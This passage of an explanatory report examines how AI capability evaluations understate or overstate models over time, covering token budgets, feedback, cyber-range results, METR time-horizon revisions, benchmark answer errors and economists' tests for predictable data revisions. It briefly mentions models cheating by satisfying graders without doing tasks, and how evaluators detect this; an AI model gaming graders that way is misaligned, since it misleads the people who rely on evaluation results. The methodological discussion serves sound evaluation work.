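Irregular also proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, this cost is high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who wants to save money would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. An evaluator who wants to know whether an attack is possible at all has to test larger budgets too, since even one expensive success shows that it is.

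AISI notes that it tested only cyber tasks, could not precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, and ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. It also cites METR's results as evidence that the gains may not extend to all software tasks.

Later tests on public benchmarks support the main finding for attacks but not for defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) limited the money a model could spend on each task instead of the number of tokens. On Cybench, which consists of hacking challenges, the openly available model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On tasks that involved searching security logs for evidence of an attack, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Success on these tasks depended more on choosing the right searches than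 on how much the model reasoned.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues examined whether the usual budgets were also too small outside cybersecurity. They tested Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task on five benchmarks and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. An attempt ended early if another model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

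The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual published budget and the largest budget tested. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | about 12 points |
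| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 points |

TerminalBench scores rose very little, but the token budget there grew by only 37%. For each tenfold increase in tokens, they improved almost as fast as scores on FrontierMath. The comparison also starts from the longest published time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas half the tasks have limits of 15 minutes or less. AISI's July summary starts from a lower budget and reports that an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The usual TerminalBench budget was therefore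 large enough to achieve most of the measured gain, but more tokens still helped.

On HealthBench, by contrast, using hundreds of times as many tokens barely changed the scores. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that more reasoning could not supply, but McFadyen and colleagues say the grading or their scaffold could also be responsible. The exact increase in tokens is uncertain for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam because the usual limits count only the tokens a model writes, while the larger budgets also count the tokens it reads.

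The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. The test used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so each is worth about 8 points, and the gain varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain. It is safer to conclude that the usual budget was too small than to expect another model to gain 12 points.

The table leaves out the two cyber tests, whose curves were among those that most clearly kept improving. Readers often cannot tell how much a published score might be understated in this way. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources of published results on these benchmarks and found that 42 did not state a token limit.

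### Whether the model knows it has succeeded

A model can use a large budget better if it knows when an answer is wrong. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model in half of the attempts whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the attempt as soon as the model succeeded. In the other half, the model saw only a message that its answer had been saved. Either way, the attempt counted as a success if any answer was correct.

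Letting the model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, even without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. Without feedback, 98% of attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer; feedback prompted it to keep searching. The researchers had removed multiple-choice questions, so the model could not try every option. On SWE-Bench Pro, further answers added 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on success.

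Hackers can usually tell whether an attempt worked, and so can programmers who can run tests. But someone who asks an expert question because they don't know the answer cannot tell the model when it is right, so a score obtained with that feedback overstates how well the model would do for them.

Even the score without feedback may be too high for such a user, because it counts a correct answer in any of the model's submissions. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it.

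AISI's cyber tests give the model realistic feedback, but they make persistence less risky than it would be on a guarded network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the model faced no penalty for triggering an alarm. A real defender might detect an intruder long before it had used 100 million tokens. Larger token budgets are probably more useful for work the target cannot observe, such as searching a copy of its software for flaws.

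### Why a fixed cap understates newer models more

AISI normally estimates cyber time horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. A fixed cap makes different models comparable. It also keeps the horizon measurable, because without a cap the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate one. For its July 2026 analysis, AISI also estimated horizons with a cap of 50 million tokens. With the higher cap, the length of task that a frontier model could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

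Progress also appeared faster with a higher token cap. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower cap, that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in the suite would have taken an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would have taken eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate extends a fitted curve beyond the longest task. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks.

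Something besides the token cap also limited the models. When the cap rose 20-fold, the frontier horizon became only about 7 times longer. If running out of tokens had been the models' only problem, AISI's relationship between human time and tokens would imply a horizon 20 to 70 times longer.

The trend became steeper because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, ranking the models by this gain gave almost the same order as ranking them by release date, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on the other two benchmarks. The pattern is strong in cybersecurity but may not apply to every dangerous capability.

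AISI explains that older models often lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a longer run mostly used more computing without achieving more. Newer models solve harder tasks, solve them more consistently, and need fewer tokens for easy ones. On the capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, the estimates imply that the newest model wrote about 40% as much text as the oldest to reach a solution.

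The size of the bias therefore changes from one generation of models to the next. If a larger budget raised an old model's score by 5 points, an evaluator cannot assume it will raise a new model's score by the same amount. Comparing both models at the same low cap does not solve the problem, because the cap may understate the newer model's abilities by more.

The bias will not keep growing on the same test either. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low score, probably because it could not do the later steps. Mythos Preview stopped improving at a high score, with little left to gain. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had still been improving at 100 million tokens. A larger budget most helps a model between these extremes, which can make progress on the hard tasks but needs a long time to finish them.

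Evaluators need harder tests to see how a larger token budget affects the latest models' scores. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved AISI's hardest practice network in every completed run, so a larger budget could not improve their scores on it. More tokens may still help on harder work, as *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) suggests for most of the agents it tested on designing computer-chip layouts. In those tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11 million tokens per task, while the openly available GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34 million. A token cap that is ample for one model can therefore limit another model's score.

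### What future users will be able to spend

A forecast of eventual capability has to state a budget, and the evaluator's budget may be a poor guide to what users will spend. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. An attacker with a single target could spend the same money on 355 attempts at it, or on fewer and much longer ones, and a government could spend far more.

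Users could also buy more tokens later as prices fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They also find that the decline slows from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

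The 13-fold figure compares the cheapest model available at each date, so an evaluator cannot apply it to the price of one model's tokens. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of science questions in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. Much of this 725-fold saving may have come from using a better model, so it does not mean that o3 itself became that much cheaper to run.

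Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If the price of its tokens fell to one-thirteenth in a year, a user with the same budget could buy 13 times as many and gain about 11 points. If the developer kept the price unchanged, the same budget would buy no more tokens and the user would gain nothing. The evaluator should therefore forecast the price of the model being tested, using the developer's past price changes or, for a model that anyone can download, the cost of renting the hardware to run it. A cheaper new model may increase the danger to the public, but its results don't revise the old model's score.

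## Keeping a record of successive scores for the same model

An evaluator needs both the original and later scores to measure how far launch scores usually fall short. If a website replaces each score with the latest one, readers can't see what evaluators believed when the model came out. Economists had the same problem with official statistics until they began to save the old figures systematically.

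### The economists' tables

Dean Croushore started building a database of old US statistics in the mid-1990s and put it online in 1999. *Forecasting with Real-Time Data Vintages* (Croushore, 2010) cites his 2001 article with Tom Stark for the first large database of this kind, now called a real-time data set. Each new vintage adds a column and leaves the old ones unchanged. For example, the November 1965 column still has the US government's estimate from that month of $609.1 billion for third-quarter output, although the February 1966 column has $613.0 billion for the same quarter.

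Keeping old figures can show that a measure performed worse than its revised history suggests. The US index of leading economic indicators once seemed very good at predicting recessions. Croushore recounts that the economists Diebold and Rudebusch compared it with the figures available at the time and found that it had actually predicted them very poorly. Its makers had changed how they calculated it after it failed, so the revised version fitted past recessions that the original had missed.

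Readers can also misinterpret a row if they don't know why its figures changed. By November 2007, the figure for the third quarter of 1965 had risen to $3,214.1 billion, mostly because the government had switched to measuring output in the prices of a later year. An economist judging an old forecast can use the last figure published before such a change. It includes better data than the first estimate but not methods the forecaster could not have known about.

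### A table for AI models

The same layout works for AI, with a row for each model on each test. The columns can be months since release, so readers can compare models at the same age. The table below gives METR's time horizon estimates for three models, with only the first revision for each. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in minutes of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time.

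| Model and release date | 0 months | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 | | | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | | 289 | 320 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 870 | about 720 | | |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and those for Opus 4.6 come from Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written by a METR employee. All three changes come from revisions to the evaluation method. GPT-5, for example, appears to have gained 55% in the six months after its release, although nobody had found a better way to use it.

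Each cell must also record how the evaluator obtained the score, because readers cannot work this out from the number alone. The records should include the exact model version, the scaffold and prompts, the token budget, the number of attempts per task, the version of the task set, the grader, and the test date, which may be months before publication. Evaluators should save the result of every attempt as well as the average, so that if someone later finds a broken task, they can remove it from both the old and new scores.

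METR does much of this by publishing its raw data, keeping its old estimates available and dating its changes. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still uses GPT-5's old horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in an FAQ answer. A reader who compared that figure with a newer model's estimate would be comparing numbers from two different versions of METR's estimates.

### Which revisions reveal capability

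A score can change for several reasons, and only some of them show that the original model can do more than its launch score suggested.

| Cause of the change | Does it reveal more capability in the original model? |
|---|---|
| Better elicitation | Yes, if the gain also appears on tasks that nobody used to develop the method |
| Larger token budget | Yes, for users who can afford it |
| More attempts per task | Yes, if the score counts the best attempt. If it is an average, more attempts only make it more precise |
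| Changed tasks | No. The test now measures something slightly different |
| Corrected grading or statistics | No, though the old score may have hidden successes that the model had already achieved |
| Silently changed model | No. The new score belongs to a different model |

Several of these causes often act at once. An evaluator can separate them by changing one thing at a time, as METR partly did when it replaced its test in January 2026.

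METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to cheat on. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, which AISI had developed. GPT-5's time horizon rose, but the time horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With estimates for older models revised down and those for newer models revised up, progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models.

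For OpenAI's o3, METR published an estimate for every combination of tasks and software:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The total rise is 25 minutes. If the tasks change first, they add 22 minutes and the software adds 3. If the software changes first, it subtracts 16 minutes and the tasks add 41. The new tasks account for most of the rise either way, but no single division is correct. Chance could explain much of the discrepancy because the margins of error are tens of minutes wide. The software may also have mattered a little, since o3 did significantly better on the old tasks with Vivaria.

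### A correction that lowered Opus 4.6's score

Five weeks later, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. It estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task would take a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and h is the time horizon, at which that chance is 50%. A larger β makes the curve steeper. METR's software had been penalising large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks in the test, so the data said little about where its success rate would fall to 50%. A shallower curve takes longer to reach that point and therefore gives a longer horizon.

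On 3 March 2026, a correction reduced Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12, with no new task attempts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The original error had tended to make weak models' horizons too short. The 2.5-hour change is small compared with the remaining uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

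Further downward revisions are likely if METR improves its methods again, because most of the reasonable alternatives it tried gave recent models shorter horizons. For example, capping every task at eight hours lowered their horizons by 10–15%. METR estimates how long some tasks would take a person, and the longest estimates are more likely to be too long than too short.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

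A benchmark's answers can also be wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the error rate had been far too low. Its publication *The Benchmark* reports that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

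Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, rose from about 35% to 72.5% after the correction. It attributes most of the increase to the corrected problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the later score as about 75%.

A rough calculation suggests that the corrections may not explain the whole increase. Epoch AI puts the original error rate on Tier 4 at 40%. If a model could never get credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score was 60%, and a score of 35% meant that the model had solved about 58% of the sound problems (0.35/0.60). If it did equally well on the corrected problems, it would now score about 58%, which is about 14 points below the later score. The corrected problems may have been easier for GPT-5.5 than the others, or the two tests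 may have used different settings. Chance could also have contributed, since the later score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem as FrontierMath. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that the company FutureHouse found published research directly contradicting the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

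Some apparent revisions come from comparing scores whose setups nobody has described. OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini gave one FrontierMath score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test gave 11%, according to a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The commenter did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher figure but suggested that it might have involved tools, a majority vote or extreme amounts of computing. Without those details, a drop from 25% to 11% might be a downward revision or might only reflect a weaker setup.

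### Two models called Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported 6 successes in 10. The model also completed Cooling Tower, a practice network no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In the ARY News article *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) wrote that Claude Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities", but also mentioned that AISI had tested a newer version.

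The two results came from different checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its development. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests used a weaker internal checkpoint, and that Anthropic gave partner organisations the stronger one on 7 April. Some people had concluded from the weaker checkpoint's results that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

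A record of scores should have two rows for Mythos Preview. The released version's first score on The Last Ones is 6 out of 10, and the 3 out of 10 came from a version that the partners never received. If an evaluator put both results in one row, a change in the model would look like a gain from elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this by stating which checkpoint they used.

The results on The Last Ones are weak evidence of an improvement by themselves. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference of at least three successes would occur about 37% of the time. But Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that the released version was much stronger.

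### How later scores become too high

A later score for the same model on the same test can overstate what the model can do, and one possible cause is leaked answers. If answers leak after training, the model may find them by searching the web, or people who build a scaffold may include them in its instructions. The model cannot memorise these answers, because its weights no longer change after release. Answers that leaked before training raise the launch score instead, and the score may then fall when an evaluator switches to private tasks.

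METR checked for leaks by recalculating time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few AI research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that the successes were probably genuine and that a few tasks had a large influence on the result.

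Leaks are harder to rule out when a developer has the answers. OpenAI owns 300 FrontierMath problems and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Those 50 are a safer test of OpenAI's models.

A model can also raise its score by cheating, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for suspicious attempts, and several people then review those attempts. If evaluators checked carefully at launch but not a year later, the score could rise because more cheating went unnoticed. Keeping the full record of every attempt lets someone apply the same check to both sets of results.

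Publishing only successes causes a different error. Suppose researchers try to improve ten old models. Three gain 20 points each and the others gain nothing, so the average revision is 6 points. If the researchers publish only the three successes, the average in the record is 20 points. The published scores may all be correct, but anyone who used them to predict the next model's revision would overestimate it.

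Luck also raises the best score when many people test the same model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and makes one attempt at each. The standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Suppose ten teams test the model with ten equally good scaffolds. The highest of their scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring team will report about 58%. A record of the best score so far would show an 8-point gain by chance alone. If the top-scoring team repeated its test, it would score 50% on average. Five attempts per task would reduce the expected error in the best score to about 3 points.

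The problem becomes worse if someone picks the best result separately for each task. With two equally good scaffolds and one attempt per task, the model in this example would appear to succeed on 75% of the tasks, because both attempts would fail on only a quarter of them. That is a pass@2 score, which overstates how often the model would succeed for a user who tries only once.

Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings for its general capabilities index, because it wants to measure the most a model can do. For its cyber index, it took the higher of two results on each part of one benchmark. Taking the higher score makes sense if one setting is better, but it also lets chance raise the score somewhat. Repeating the test with the higher-scoring setup, preferably on new tasks, would show how much of the gain was real.

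### Why so few cells are filled

Evaluators seldom re-test old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models when it changed its tasks. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others needed major changes to the scaffold. METR also left out models that were far behind the best ones when they were released. The record may therefore contain little evidence of how much weaker models gain after release. METR warns that its coverage of new models is incomplete too. A time horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it prioritizes models whose results will inform a risk assessment.

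A model's row of scores can also end because the test has become too easy. METR now warns that its time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. If a better scaffold raised a model's horizon from 20 hours to 40, METR could not measure the gain with its current tasks.

Many published scores would be hard to place in the table. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract details from AI evaluations in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Of about 4,760 papers whose full text they could process, only 18.4% stated when the test took place, which a later reader needs to know to put a score in the right column. Among 524 papers on models that can reason before answering, 111 (21.2%) stated whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. If a paper omits this, readers can't tell whether a later gain came from a new technique or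 from turning reasoning on.

These percentages may not apply to dangerous capability evaluations, which the audit did not study separately. The audit also covered only what the papers reported, and some researchers may have recorded the missing details without publishing them. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist for future papers. Its 13 items include the exact model version, the date, the reasoning mode, the tools and the scaffold.

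### Planning the retest at launch

Evaluators could fill the table more reliably by deciding at launch which models to retest and when. They might choose a random sample of each year's models and test them again after 6, 12 and 24 months. Because they would choose the models before seeing any retest results, the sample would not favour those that had gained the most. They would also have to commit to publishing every result, including those that showed no improvement.

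Each retest should include the original setup as well as the best methods then available. Suppose a model scored 40% at launch. A year later, it scores 42% with the original setup and 55% with a better scaffold and a larger budget. Of the 15-point revision, 13 points reflect the new methods and the other 2 are probably chance. If the model had scored 52% with the original setup, the evaluators would have reason to suspect that the developer had changed the model or the service that runs it.

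The sample of tasks should also stay fixed, and some of the tasks should stay private so that nobody can tune a scaffold to them. If a task turns out to be faulty, the evaluators can correct it and regrade the launch attempts too. If the tasks become too easy, they can add harder ones and run both the old and new sets for a while, as METR did.

The evaluators would also need access to the original model after newer ones replaced it. This is simple for a model that anyone can download. For other models, the developer would have to keep the old version running or store it for later tests. METR had to test two older models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, on its new tasks before their developer withdrew them.

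Someone also has to pay for the work year after year. Croushore notes that many economic data sets stop growing when the researcher who built them moves on to another topic. His own database has continued with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the University of Richmond. A government institute that already tests new models could support a similar record of AI scores, and researchers could then apply economists' tests for predictable revisions to it.

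## Testing whether revisions can be predicted

Economists can test whether anyone could have predicted the revisions once they have enough first and later estimates. The usual tests start from two simplified accounts, noise and news, which imply different patterns in the record. Mankiw, Runkle and Shapiro applied these accounts in 1984 to early figures for the US money supply.

### Noise and news

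Let F be the first estimate, L the final one, and R = L − F the revision. Under the noise account, the first estimate equals the final value plus an error:

F = L + e

where e is unrelated to L. This would happen if an agency surveyed a small sample of firms and published the result as it stood. The error adds to the spread of the first estimates, so Var(F) = Var(L) + Var(e). And because R = −e, the revision is unrelated to the final value but negatively related to the first estimate, with Cov(R, F) = −Var(e). An unusually high first estimate probably contains a positive error, so it tends to come down later.

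Under the news account, the final value equals the first estimate plus a surprise:

L = F + s

where s is unrelated to F. This would happen if the agency used everything it knew to forecast the final figure. Now the final values vary more, because Var(L) = Var(F) + Var(s). The revision is unrelated to the first estimate and positively related to the final value, with Cov(R, L) = Var(s).

| | Noise | News |
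|---|---|---|
| Which estimates vary more | First | Final |
| Correlation of revision with first estimate | Negative | Zero |
| Correlation of revision with final estimate | Zero | Positive |

Suppose final growth rates have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1. Under noise, every extra point in the first estimate predicts a downward revision of 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 points, so a figure 5 points above average will be revised down by 1 point on average. Under news, the best prediction of the revision is always zero.

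An agency can partly choose which account applies. In Croushore's example, a survey puts output growth at 1.2%, while employment and productivity data imply 2.5% and income data imply 0.8%. An agency that publishes 1.2% is reporting its sample, including its noise. If past data show that the three sources deserve equal weight, the agency could instead publish their average, 1.5%, as a forecast of the final figure.

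The standard test, named after Mincer and Zarnowitz, fits the equation

R = α + βF + u

to past revisions, where u is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. For an efficient estimate, α and β are both zero. If β is zero but α isn't, the first estimates are biased by a constant amount. A negative β is the sign of noise. Economists then add other facts that were available at the time, such as interest rates, and none of them should help to predict the revision either. To test the noise account, they fit F = a + bL, which should give an intercept of zero and a slope of one. Real data can fail both tests, because an error may be related to both the first and the final estimate.

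### What economists found for output

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise*, tested US output figures from 1976 to 1982. Revisions to annualized growth, from the estimate published 15 days after a quarter to the final one, had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the early estimate showed no growth, one could be only 80% confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%.

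These large revisions were also unpredictable. The standard deviation of growth rose from 4.0 points in the early estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, as the news account implies. Revisions were not significantly correlated with earlier estimates, and neither interest rates nor share prices helped predict them. The main exception was a small upward revision between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter ended.

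Early figures for the money supply, by contrast, had looked like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the difference may come from how the agencies worked. BEA staff met to adjust their output estimates before publishing them. The Federal Reserve both measured and controlled the money supply, so it may have been reluctant to adjust the figures using its own judgement.

In 1985, Walsh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, applied the tests from the money-supply study to output figures for 1976 to 1983. He too found that the early output estimates were unbiased, but some were inefficient. When BEA's 45-day estimate was one point higher than its 15-day estimate, the final figure was on average another 1.1 points higher, so BEA had raised its estimate only about half as far as it should have.

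Other countries' revisions were much easier to predict. Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000), in *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, ran the Mincer–Zarnowitz test on G7 data ending in 1997. The table gives the slope β and the share of the variation in revisions that the first estimate predicted.

| Country | Slope, full sample | Share predicted, full sample | Share predicted, 1988–1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
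| Italy | −0.64 | 62% | 28% |
| UK | −0.52 | 52% | 46% |
| Japan | −0.41 | 42% | 32% |
| Germany | −0.48 | 40% | 56% |
| Canada | −0.39 | 27% | 0% |
| France | −0.24 | 7% | 8% |
| US | −0.10 | 2% | 0% |

The British figures fit the noise account well. The first estimate for early 1971, for instance, showed output falling by 4.7% in one quarter, but the final figure was a fall of 1.2%. British first estimates were also too low on average, by about one percentage point at an annual rate.

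A pattern found afterwards may not have been usable at the time, so Faust and colleagues also tried to correct each first estimate using only earlier revisions. This cut the mean squared error by about half for the UK and a third for Japan, but raised it by 7% for the US. The test makes the method look slightly better than it is because it assumes that final figures arrive after a year.

They also tested whether elections predicted revisions. In Japan, the last growth figure before a national election was later revised down by about 0.3 percentage points more than other figures, or more than one point at an annual rate. The effect was clearest in investment, and firms may delay investing until they know who has won. An agency's usual methods would miss such a delay, so the revisions don't necessarily mean that officials manipulated the data.

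In *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved* (2008), Aruoba found that revisions to the major US economic series did not average zero, were large compared with the original figures, and were predictable from information available at the time.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about statistical significance, because a short record can make a biased estimate look efficient. In Mankiw and Shapiro's data, real growth averaged 2.0% in the 15-day estimates and 2.4% in the final ones. With 28 quarters and a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the standard error of that 0.4-point difference is 2.2/√28, or about 0.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Faust and colleagues found almost the same average revision for the US, about 0.1 points a quarter or 0.4 a year, but it was statistically significant in their sample of 132 quarters.

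A long record, however, may combine periods in which the agency worked differently. The estimated US bias was close to zero in the last ten years of Faust and colleagues' data, either because BEA had improved or because ten years was too short to detect a remaining bias.

The studies also used different final figures. Mankiw and Shapiro used series with constant definitions, while Faust and colleagues used the figures current in April 1999. Croushore warns that an apparent bias can come from later changes in definition that nobody could have predicted. Fernandez and Swanson (2017), in *Further Evidence on the Usefulness of Real-Time Datasets for Economic Forecasting*, show that the growth figure for the last quarter of 1959 fell in steps from 1% to 0.5% over the following decades, probably because the definition of output had changed.

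Fernandez and Swanson also judged efficiency by how well a model could predict figures that were not used to fit it. Early money figures were efficient by this test, but early output and price figures were not. This reverses the findings of the 1980s. An evaluator who reports that revisions are predictable should therefore state the period, how the final score was defined and whether the prediction used only information available at the time.

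### Downward revisions to US employment

US employment figures have recently had a run of downward revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates employment every month from a survey of employers. Once a year, it adjusts the March figure to match a nearly complete count from tax records (BLS, 2026). Over the previous ten years, these adjustments had changed the level of employment by an average of 0.2%, up or down.

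The adjustment lowered employment by 598,000 for March 2024, and Reuters (2026) reported a reduction of 862,000 for March 2025. Revising the level of employment by about 0.5% can greatly change its estimated growth. Together with other updates, the latter adjustment cut the estimate of jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

Sheehan (2026) reports in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* that the preliminary revision for March 2026 is another reduction, but of only 79,000. BLS will publish the final figure in February 2027. Sheehan describes a strong tendency for the figures to come down, but the median forecast of 20 economists was an upward revision of 183,000, according to Li Jia (2026) in a Chinese-language report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Three reductions in a row are weak evidence of bias, because three revisions in the same direction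 would occur a quarter of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

The 2025 revision also shows that a revision can become predictable even if the first estimate was not inefficient. Shortly before BLS published it, economists expected a reduction of 750,000 to 900,000 because new tax-record figures had already come out. BLS did not have those figures when it made its monthly estimates. Similarly, if someone publishes a much better scaffold a month after a model's release, everyone can predict that the model's score will rise. The launch score was inefficient only if the evaluators could have predicted the rise at launch.

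### Applying the tests to AI scores

Evaluators need to adjust AI scores before using these tests. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so better elicitation can add at most 5 points to a model that scores 95% at launch, but up to 50 points to one that scores 50%. High launch scores will therefore tend to have small revisions, which looks like noise even if the launch scores contained no error. Near zero, a large relative improvement can look trivial when measured in percentage points.

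Log-odds largely avoid this problem. For a success rate p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. This takes a model from 50% to 73%, from 95% to 98%, or from 2% to 5%.

The table below uses invented figures for eight models, tested at launch and again a year later with the best methods then available. The last column shows whether the model's capability curve was still rising at the token cap used at launch.

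| Model (invented) | Launch score | Later score | Revision in points | Revision in log-odds | Curve still rising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 46% | +26 | +1.23 | Yes |
| B | 35% | 45% | +10 | +0.42 | No |
| C | 50% | 75% | +25 | +1.10 | Yes |
| D | 60% | 70% | +10 | +0.44 | No |
| E | 70% | 77% | +7 | +0.36 | No |
| F | 80% | 93% | +13 | +1.20 | Yes |
| G | 88% | 92% | +4 | +0.45 | No |
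| H | 95% | 98% | +3 | +0.95 | Yes |

The revisions look like noise when measured in percentage points, but only because scores cannot exceed 100%. In percentage points, their correlation with the launch scores is −0.75, which is statistically significant even with eight models, and the standard deviation of the scores falls from 26 points at launch to 20 a year later. In log-odds, which have no upper limit, the correlation is only −0.11 and the standard deviation hardly changes, from 1.41 to 1.42.

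The launch scores are still not efficient. The average revision is 0.77 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.14, so the launch scores were too low on average. The capability curves also help predict the revisions. Models whose curves were still rising gained 1.12 on average, and the others gained 0.42. An evaluator who tested only whether the launch score predicted the revision would have missed both patterns.

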